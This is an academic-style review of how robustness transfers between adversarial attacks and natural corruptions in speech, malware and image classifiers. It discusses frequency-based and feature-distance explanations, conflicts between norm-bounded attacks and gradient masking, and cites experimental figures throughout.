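The contrast between voice and malware may come from how closely the two representations of each input correspond. A sound wave and its full STFT contain the same information, and a small change to one is a small change to the other. A program and a malware scanner's features have no such relationship. This interpretation does not appear in any of these studies, but research on malware supports parts of it.

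*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) notes that the mapping from programs to features usually can't be reversed and has no usable gradient. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that valid changes to a program have side effects on its features. Suppose a scanner counts the functions a program imports and measures its file size. PGD might lower the count from 40 to 39.6 without changing the file size, but no real program can import 39.6 functions. An attacker who adds an import raises the count to 41 and may also increase the file size. Training on the first change may not prepare the scanner for the second.

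Converting programs into images complicates this. If an image preserves every byte, anyone can recover the file from it, but slightly changing all the bytes would almost certainly break the program. The important property is therefore that small changes to the features produce valid objects, which a reversible mapping doesn't guarantee.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks. It worked as well as realistic training for a detector of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It helped a text classifier only a little and a malware detector not at all, however many examples they used. The botnet result shows that training examples don't have to correspond to real objects. However, the realistic botnet attack also changed features, within limits that hold for real network traffic, whereas the realistic attacks in the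 other two tasks changed the sentence or program itself.

To explain these results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes. If a realistic attack moves an example's features by $u$ and an unrealistic one moves them by $v$, the cosine similarity

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

is 1 when both move in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. They measured size as "aggressiveness", the distance an attack moves an example divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants. Unrealistic training helped where the two attacks moved examples in similar directions and by similar amounts. In the malware task, the unrealistic changes pointed elsewhere and were much smaller.

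This explanation also fits the voice results. Linearity and Parseval's theorem guarantee that a faint waveform attack has a small effect on the spectrum. Such attacks also tend towards high frequencies, so their direction is similar to F-SAT's. Neither property holds for programs, where a harmless edit can move the features a long way in a direction that PGD never produces.

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that training an Android malware detector on one attack that rewrites an app's code also protected it against another such attack. This did not hold for every pair of program-level attacks, and training on feature-space attacks gave little protection against program-level ones. Transfer therefore seems to depend on what the attacks change, even when both produce working programs.

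Voice detection also does not always benefit from the close match between wave and spectrum. Delaying a 2,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a millisecond inverts it, which is a huge change to the wave, although the tone sounds the same. Parseval's theorem gives no reason to expect protection against manipulations that are large in this sense, such as time-stretch. Adding F-SAT to augmentation raised average accuracy by only 2.7 points across the ordinary manipulations that Zhang and colleagues tested, including noise, filters and time-stretch, partly because augmentation had already raised it to 86.3%.

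A further experiment on malware could test whether PGD training failed because of the shape of its changes or because they were invalid. A researcher could train the image-based detector on images with a few strongly altered patches, placed where MalGuise makes its changes, without checking whether the corresponding programs run. If this protected against MalGuise, the failure of PGD training would be due to the shape of its changes. Generating these images would also take far less time than producing working malware. In the experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD needed 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that modified real programs needed 45 seconds.

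## Image classifiers trained on noise, blur and other corruptions

Image researchers were arguing about cross-attack transfer years before the speech and malware experiments. They studied manipulations called corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. In 2018, one group found that training a network on one corruption gave it almost no protection against others. Two years later, another group found that training on ordinary random noise helped against many. Researchers have since explained transfer by how fine the details are that a corruption changes, or by how similarly a neural network represents two corruptions.

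### Better than people on one corruption, close to chance on another

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) began by comparing three existing networks with human observers on twelve corruptions. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. They were more robust than the networks to nearly all the corruptions.

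The researchers then trained new networks from scratch, each on one kind of corruption. They used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and photos from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each network easily beat people on the corruption it was trained on. On other corruptions, it sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photos and sometimes worse.

The most surprising failure was between two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel's brightness, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other. Broader training barely helped. Two more networks were each trained on every kind of image in the experiment except one of the two noises, and they scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise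 scored over 70%.

### Gaussian noise at the right strength

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ordinary ImageNet photos and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. Gaussian noise changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Heavy noise worked best, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

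Training the network on Gaussian noise raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, has 15 corruptions at five strengths each. Gaussian noise is one of the 15, so some of the gain comes from training on a corruption that is also in the test. But accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photos fell by only 0.2 points.

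Accuracy rose by 11 points on glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, by 10 on pixelated images and by 9 on JPEG compression, but by only 4 on motion blur and 2 on snow. It stayed the same when brightness or contrast changed, and fell by 2 points on fog.

Protection also carried over from one type of noise to another. Training on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas and isn't among the 15 corruptions, raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 26 points. Training on Gaussian noise itself raised it by 29 points at the single best strength and by 38 points at the strengths used in the test, so speckle training has a gain ratio of 0.90 or 0.68, respectively. Gaussian training also raised accuracy on impulse noise, which is closely related to salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%.

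### Why the two studies disagree

Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment used much stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues reduced each image to 30% of its contrast and then added uniform noise between $-w$ and $w$, with $w$ as high as 0.9. At the strongest level, this noise has a standard deviation of $0.9/\sqrt{3} = 0.52$. Relative to the image's contrast, that is as strong as a standard deviation of $0.52/0.3 = 1.73$ on a full-contrast photo, about three and a half times the best strength in the later study. However, four of the seven noisy levels used in training fall below 0.5 by the same calculation, so the strength of the noise may not fully explain the failure.

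The strength of the test noise may matter too. In their main results, Geirhos and colleagues report near-chance scores for noise of one intermediate strength, and they leave the other strengths to a supplement. The main scores therefore don't rule out partial protection against milder noise. ImageNet-C scores average over five strengths, so they would reflect such protection.

Rusak and colleagues also continued the training of a finished network, which in their tests worked better than training on noise from scratch, the method Geirhos and colleagues had used. They made a similar comparison with Ford and colleagues, who had trained a different design, InceptionV3, from scratch with noise of random strength up to 0.4 in every image. Ford and colleagues' recipe raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.8% to 42.7%. Continuing the training of a finished InceptionV3, with noise of strength 0.4 in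 half the images, raised it from 41.6% to 49.5%, about twice the gain.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, also trained networks on all corruptions but one, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Their results were very different from the 11% to 14% above. Accuracy on impulse noise was 54.3% after ordinary training and 90.2% after training on the other corruptions, which included two other kinds of noise. They left out each of 13 corruptions in turn, and accuracy on the missing one improved in every case except brightness. A network can therefore learn to handle a kind of noise it has never seen, at least at the moderate strengths in this benchmark.

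### Fine detail and broad shading

Yin and colleagues explain transfer using spatial frequency, which is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across a given width. Gradual changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, have low frequencies, while fine detail, such as fur or the grain of a noisy photo, has high ones. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a pattern that repeats once across the image has a low frequency, and one that alternates from pixel to pixel repeats 16 times, which is the highest frequency possible.

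Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail but leaves broad shading fairly intact, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail. This also helps against blur, which removes fine detail. But fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies, which the network now depends on more.

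To test this, the researchers added noise of a single frequency to each image $X$:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern with one frequency and direction, scaled to a total size of 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The test used each wave pattern in turn, at the same strength. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. In a related test with noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the noise-trained network's error rate.

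The table shows how Gaussian noise training changed accuracy in both studies, in percentage points:

| Corruption | Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | +24.6 | +25.3 | +32 |
| Glass blur | +23.7 | +10.3 | +11 |
| Defocus blur | −0.9 | +2.7 | +8 |
| Fog | −18.0 | −9.8 | −2 |
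| Contrast | −25.2 | −8.7 | 0 |

The first two columns show clear negative transfer on fog and contrast, as the explanation predicts. It almost disappears in the third column, although both ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, while Rusak and colleagues left half of theirs clean. A network that regularly trains on clean images can probably keep using fine detail where it is intact, and so depend less on the frequencies that fog changes. The harm from adding noise therefore seems to depend on the training recipe.

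Another experiment removed high frequencies directly by putting a filter in front of the network. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3% and on shot noise from 67.7% to 74.5%, but lowered it on fog from 90.0% to 81.9% and on contrast from 82.3% to 69.2%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the filter produces the same pattern of gains and losses without noise in training. Training on optimised attacks can cause much larger losses. Rusak and colleagues report that one ResNet-50 trained this way classified 5.8% of foggy images correctly, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary one.

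Yin and colleagues tried to use this explanation to protect a network against fog, but it failed. They trained the network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of a photo's content.

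### Distance in a network's feature space

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose that training helps to the extent that some of its images resemble the test corruption. They measure resemblance in the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network, the list of numbers from which it computes its verdict. If $g(x)$ is that list for image $x$, the effect of a manipulation $t$ is the average shift it causes:

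$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(t(x)) - g(x)\big]$$

Training usually draws on many manipulations. The minimal sample distance compares the average shift from the test corruption $c$ with the nearest shift in a set $A$ of training manipulations:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

Suppose the layer had only two numbers and fog shifted them by $(3, 4)$ on average. If the training manipulations shifted them by $(0, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$, the distances would be 4.2 and 1, so $d = 1$. The average training shift, $(1.5, 2)$, is 2.5 away from the fog shift, but Mintun and colleagues argue that the average doesn't matter, because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise, errors stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

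To test whether the distance predicts errors, they trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple manipulations, such as rotation and colour changes. For each corruption, they then computed the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if both put the 512 networks in the same order. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise, but it was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

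Some of the close pairs come from quite different operations. Overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur, and training that included such shifts helped against it. Noise added in square patches is close to glass blur, probably because both scatter pixels at random. This kind of similarity might also explain why noise-like manipulations protected against one another in the speech experiment, although nobody has measured the distances there.

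If similarity is what helps, training methods that do well on ImageNet-C may do worse on corruptions unlike those in it. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in feature space. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network did about equally well on both sets, and fixed the selection method before looking at how other training methods performed. The table gives the reduction in error compared with ordinary training, in percentage points:

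| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple manipulations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment alters images by disturbing their representation inside a network. In adversarial noise training, a second network generates the noise that most increases the classifier's errors. This training did about as well on ImageNet-C as plain Gaussian noise, and kept about two fifths of that gain on the new set. Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. AugMix's result fits the idea that a broad set of manipulations is more likely to include one close to an unfamiliar corruption. The new set isn't simply harder, because five other networks that don't rely mainly on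 augmentation showed no consistent drop on it.

### Where the two predictions differ

Under both explanations, training on noise should help against other noise and do little for fog. They differ on defocus blur. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so the two don't look alike, but a network that ignores fine detail should cope with both. The 8-point gain that Rusak and colleagues found supports the frequency explanation, but the small loss on CIFAR-10 does not.

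Mintun and colleagues chose their set of dissimilar corruptions by distance from the corruptions in ImageNet-C, which include three kinds of noise. Their measure places blue noise, whose energy is mostly at high frequencies, far from ImageNet-C. Yet adversarial noise training cut the error on blue noise from 68.6% to 35.8%, and they concede that the measure may have failed here. The same training raised the error on two corruptions that vary mainly at low frequencies, from 37.5% to 41.0% on brown noise and from 71.7% to 75.5% on plasma noise. On these three corruptions, frequency predicts the outcome better than distance does.

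Distance also can't predict negative transfer, where training on one corruption raises the error on another. A large distance implies only that training won't help. Patch Gaussian training raised the error on CIFAR-10 images with chromatic aberration (slightly misaligned colours) from 42.9% to 59.5%. The frequency explanation does predict losses in some cases, such as fog.

Fog noise is the clearest case that frequency fails to explain. A corruption's spectrum shows how much it changes an image at each frequency but not how those changes are arranged, so two corruptions with the same spectrum can look different. Distance in feature space could reflect that difference, though nobody seems to have measured it for fog noise. Frequency also does little to explain the effects of training on mixed manipulations. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with AutoAugment, a learned mixture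 of image manipulations, after removing its explicit changes to contrast and brightness. Accuracy on images with altered contrast still rose from 82% to 95%. Some of the remaining manipulations may have resembled a change of contrast.

Both measures require examples of the corruption, so they are of little use against a completely unknown one. Frequency is better for identifying which cue the network has stopped using, while distance more reliably predicts which of many training mixtures will work best against a known corruption.

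### What still holds for current vision models

Recent experiments still give conflicting results on transfer between noise and blur. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) continued training a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred photos from 64.9% to as much as 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy ones. Training on noise also barely changed accuracy on blurred photos.

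Gao and colleagues classify blur as a low-frequency corruption and noise as a high-frequency one, so the lack of transfer seems consistent with the frequency explanation under their classification. Yin and colleagues classify blur as high-frequency because it changes an image's fine detail, which implies that training on noise should have helped against blur.

Gao and colleagues' training may have been too brief and too mild. They used 10,000 photos for at most ten passes, so each network trained on no more than 100,000 examples, with noise of strength 0.26 or less. Rusak and colleagues made at least 30 passes through more than a million photos, with noise of strength 0.5. Gao and colleagues also found that blur training hardly changed the network's internal features, which suggests that the network had not learned to use different cues.

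Training on blurred images early on can protect a classifier against noise. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), a small network trained this way did better than an ordinary one on Gaussian noise, impulse noise, snow and frost, but worse on changes in brightness and contrast. The frequency explanation predicts this pattern for a network that relies less on fine detail.

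Noise in a narrow band of frequencies still reveals weaknesses in newer systems. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used such noise to test language models that accept images. The noise did the most damage at the frequencies where the models were best at detecting faint patterns, even though it was equally strong overall at every frequency. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that the wording of the text prompt changes which frequencies such a model uses, so the vision component alone doesn't determine them.

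Sensitivity to noise can also come from preprocessing. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traced the noise sensitivity of CLIP vision transformers, which learn from images paired with text, to the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network. Replacing the constants made the models more resistant. When two models differ in their resistance to noise, the difference may therefore come from their preprocessing rather than the corruptions they trained on.

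The larger change is in the training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search of 400 million web images easily turned up pictures with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression as ImageNet-C. For a model trained on such a collection, a good ImageNet-C score reflects both training on similar corruptions and transfer to new ones. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, reports the best ImageNet-C results among the large models it compares, but that doesn't show how well the model handles corruptions absent from its training data. Large models can also fail on familiar corruptions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that six models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to nine kinds of everyday image editing, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness.

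Li and colleagues designed six artificial corruptions, such as rebuilding a photo as a mosaic of other pictures, so that transfer could be tested again. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images in feature space, the corrupted images are about 70 from the web collection, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Average accuracy across 58 models was much lower on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. The lower accuracy alone doesn't prove poor transfer, because the researchers set the strongest level of corruption so that either people or a particular vision transformer would do no better than chance.

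They also tested 19 people on the same images. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, even on corruptions chosen to be absent from the models' training data. The human advantage that Geirhos and colleagues measured in 2018 therefore no longer holds for the strongest models.

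## Norm-bounded and spatial attacks on image classifiers

An attacker who computes a change for a specific classifier can fool it with a much smaller change than fog or noise, which are not aimed at any particular classifier. Adversarial training limits the size of these changes, but size can be measured in several ways, and training under one measure may protect only partly under another.

### Three ways to measure a change

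Suppose an image has two pixels, and an attacker brightens one by 3 units and the other by 4, so that $\delta = (3, 4)$. The three usual measures, called norms, give this change different sizes:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_1 = 3 + 4 = 7, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max(3, 4) = 4$$

The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the pixels, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel. The changes within a fixed limit form a shape called a ball. For an image with two pixels, the ball is a diamond under L1, a circle under L2 and a square under L-infinity.

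On real images, common L-infinity and L1 limits each allow attacks that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A common L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, lets an attacker change every value by that much, which gives the perturbation an L1 norm of about 96. A common L1 limit of 12 rules out that attack but lets an attacker change 12 values from 0 to 1.

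Spatial attacks move the content of an image instead of adding something to it. Rotation and translation move the whole image, while elastic warping moves each pixel by a small amount similar to that of its neighbours. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the pixel values along it by their full range, so a barely visible spatial change can lie far outside all three norm balls.

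### Thirty-two attacks of five types

In a 2019 study of transfer between perturbation types, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. They used L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, elastic warping, and a new attack that alters an image's JPEG coefficients. Each type came in six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks, and they tested every network on all of them.

Training against one norm attack partly protected against the others. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against all other types. This was true at every strength at which L-infinity training helped, so Kang and colleagues suggest that L2 may be the better choice for training, although L-infinity was more popular.

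Elastic training transferred poorly. At high strengths, it generally improved accuracy against strong warping but lowered it against every other type of attack. Kang and colleagues attribute this to training against larger changes, so they seem to be comparing it with milder elastic training rather than with an undefended network.

Kang and colleagues tested each attack at a range of strengths because the limits for different attacks have different units. An L-infinity limit of 8 restricts how much each pixel's brightness may change, while an elastic limit of 4 restricts how far pixels may move, and the two need not be equally severe. If a network withstands the first and fails against the second, protection may have failed to transfer, or the second attack may have been stronger. They therefore chose the weakest setting of each attack so that training against it barely reduced accuracy on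 clean images, and the strongest so that it either greatly reduced the accuracy of trained networks or produced images that confused people. They drew only conclusions that would hold under any rescaling of the strengths. When they deliberately cut the ranges unevenly, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

Their L1 results are the least certain. Tramèr and Boneh later tested the same L1 attack on undefended networks and found it far weaker than their own attack, so some of the apparent protection against L1 attacks may not be real.

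### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a classifier could withstand two kinds of attack at once, even in principle. They used a simple model of data in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input has one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

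Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is shifted slightly towards the label. If $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, then $\eta = 0.02$. A single weak feature has the right sign 50.8% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

An L-infinity attack with a limit of $2\eta = 0.04$ can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, so that they all indicate the wrong label on average, but it barely changes the strong feature. An L1 attack with a limit of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1. If the same attack were spread over the weak features, it would change their sum, which is typically around 200, by only 2. A classifier can therefore withstand the first attack by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the weak ones.

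No combination of the two avoids the problem. After the L-infinity attack, an input with the label $+1$ has a strong feature that points to $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$. After the L1 attack, an input with the label $-1$ looks exactly the same. Any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them, so its average accuracy under the two attacks is at most 50%, no better than a constant guess. The toy detector with cues $a$ and $b$ failed for the same reason, but here the conflict persists in data with random variation.

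For translations, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary slightly around $+1$ or $-1$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction can place it in any of $7 \times 7 = 49$ positions. If a classifier relies on the value at the strong feature's usual position, a shift replaces that value with a weak feature's. The weak values vary widely, so the attacker can usually choose a shift that puts a misleading value there. The strong value is hard to identify in its new position because many weak values are also close to $+1$ or $-1$.

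The classifier can withstand such shifts by ignoring all the positions that the strong feature might occupy and adding up the other features, whose sum does not depend on their order. But those are the weak features, which L-infinity noise can reverse. If the strong feature can move to $N$ positions, the average error rate over the two attacks is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

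The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, so with enough possible positions no classifier does much better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are far more complicated, but they suspect that networks learn superficial statistics with some of the same properties.

### Useful but fragile features

The strong feature in this model is robust to small L-infinity changes and fragile under L1, so it makes no sense to call a feature robust without naming the attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, build this into their definitions. A feature $f$ is any number computed from the input, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker has made the worst change in a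 permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any feature that predicts the label well, even one that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photos contain many such features and that classifiers are vulnerable because they use them. Adversarial training makes these features harmful to use, so the classifier stops relying on them.

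"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes training a classifier on images that look mislabelled to a person. A CIFAR-10 photo, say of a dog, was given a faint perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and was then labelled "cat". A new network trained only on such images classified 63.3% of unaltered test photos correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every dog photo was perturbed and labelled as a cat, every cat photo as some other fixed class, and so on. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations towards "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in photos of real cats.

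In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack. This supports the idea that adversarial training works by changing which features a network uses.

Ilyas and colleagues apply their account to transfer between models. For transfer between attacks, it predicts the same as the shared-cue explanation does, with protection where two attacks reverse the same features and possible losses where they reverse different ones. Predicting the result for a given pair of attacks, though, requires measuring which features each one reverses.

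It also does not cover every successful attack. Ilyas and colleagues note that other researchers have built adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights. If training only removed such blind spots, we would learn little from it about the cues a classifier uses.

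### The measured cost of training on two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also measured the conflict on real images. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on L-infinity attacks, on L1 attacks, or on whichever of the two did more harm to each image. The last column of the table gives accuracy against an attacker who can choose either attack for each image. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Trained on | Clean images | L-infinity | L1 | Either |
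|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

L1 training has a gain ratio of 0.75 against L-infinity attacks, while L-infinity training has a ratio of only 0.25 against L1 attacks. If the two defenses didn't conflict, one classifier could have matched the best score against each attack and reached 66.2% against an attacker free to choose between them. Training on both attacks reached 61.1%, about five points lower. The conflict is much milder than in the theory, where accuracy can't average more than 50% over the two attacks. CIFAR-10 photos evidently contain some features that survive both attacks, at least at these strengths.

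Robustness transferred less between L-infinity and spatial attacks. A classifier trained on rotations and translations had 0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks. One trained on L-infinity attacks had 71.0% accuracy against them, but only 8.7% when the attacker could also rotate or shift the image. Training on both kinds of attack raised accuracy against the combined attack to 65.7%.

Some of the remaining drop in accuracy may come from the training method rather than the images. Rotating a photo leaves black areas at its edges, so a simple program could send images with black edges to the rotation-trained classifier and all others to the one trained on noise. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would achieve the best possible average over the two attacks, yet joint training didn't produce a network that does this. The jointly trained networks classified all their training images correctly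 even under attack, which suggests they had memorised many of them.

Training on two attacks also leaves a classifier vulnerable to combinations of them. When the attacker combined a partial rotation or shift with weaker noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining L1 and L-infinity changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. A defence can defeat these attacks by making the gradient zero or misleading, even though changes that fool the classifier still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

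It produced the false transfer that Tramèr and Boneh found in classifiers of handwritten digits, which they trained on a collection called MNIST. They attacked each classifier with PGD under an L2 limit, and also with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's verdicts and no gradients. These are the percentages of correct verdicts, with the last column counting only images that withstood every L2 attack they tried:

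| Trained on | PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
| L-infinity | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| L2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |

L-infinity training transfers fully to L2 attacks when measured with PGD alone, with a gain ratio of 1.05, but the ratio is only 0.04 when measured with all the attacks.

The cause lies in the network's first layer. L-infinity training had taught it to ignore any pixel value below about 0.3, by computing

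$$z = \max\big(0,\; a(x - 0.3)\big)$$

for some positive $a$. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are background, with a value of 0. The L-infinity attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3, so it could not push the background over the threshold. This is a real defence against that attack. An L2 attack can raise a few pixels to 0.5 or more and get past the threshold, but at $x = 0$ the slope of $z$ is zero, so the gradient gives no hint about which pixels to raise. Taking more steps doesn't help PGD if every step starts from a flat surface. The Boundary Attack has no use for the slope and finds the harmful pixels anyway.

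An attack without gradients has less information, so it should normally do less damage, as it does in the first and third rows. If it does more, the gradients are probably misleading. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found that gradient-free L1 attacks did not do more damage than gradient-based ones, but they tested L-infinity attacks only with PGD, so gradient masking could still account for part of the 0.75 ratio from L1 to L-infinity. Kang and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, so the same doubt applies to their results.

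Training a classifier on all three norms didn't solve the problem on MNIST. It learned the same thresholds and scored only 52.4% against an attacker who could choose any of the three, while classifiers trained separately on each norm reached 91.1% for L-infinity, 78.5% for L1 and 71.8% for L2. Masking makes the training attacks fail too, so it lowers the training loss just as real resistance would.

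### Protection against the norms in between

The L2 norm lies between L1 and L-infinity, so a classifier that withstands both L1 and L-infinity attacks gets some protection against L2 attacks without training on them. Croce and Hein (2019) calculated the amount of protection in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*.

For the two-pixel image, suppose a classifier withstands every change with an L1 norm of up to 3 and every change with an L-infinity norm of up to 2. The change $(2.5, 1)$ exceeds both limits, since its L1 norm is 3.5 and its L-infinity norm is 2.5. But it is halfway between $(3, 0)$, which is within the L1 limit, and $(2, 2)$, which is within the L-infinity limit. In a linear classifier, $(2.5, 1)$ therefore moves the score by the average of the amounts the other two move it. Since neither of those pushes the score across the decision threshold,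 $(2.5, 1)$ doesn't either.

The same argument covers every mixture of permitted changes. These mixtures fill the convex hull of the two balls, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the diamond and the square. One edge of the hull runs from $(3, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, and its distance from the origin is $6/\sqrt5 = 2.68$. The classifier therefore withstands every change with an L2 norm below 2.68. The two balls alone would guarantee this only up to $\sqrt5 = 2.24$, the distance to $(2, 1)$, where the edges of the diamond and the square cross.

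For limits $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$, neither of which makes the other redundant, the hull guarantees robustness in the L$p$ norm up to

$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

where $\alpha$ is now the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. In the example, $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty = 1.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $q = 2$, which gives $3/\sqrt{1.25} = 2.68$ again.

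The difference grows with the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, with limits of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, the convex hull of the two balls guarantees protection against L2 changes of up to 0.61, compared with 0.22 for the balls alone. Researchers often test L2 attacks at 0.5, which only the hull's guarantee would cover.

Neural networks are not linear, which limits the result. Many common ones use a different linear formula in each region of possible images, and the hull argument holds only inside a region. Croce and Hein therefore designed a training method that pushes the borders of these regions away from the training images. With small limits on the size of the changes, they proved that 35.4% of CIFAR-10 test images withstood every permitted L1, L2 and L-infinity change. None of the methods they compared it with got above 2%. But the method also raised the error rate on clean images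 to 47.0%, twice that of ordinary training.

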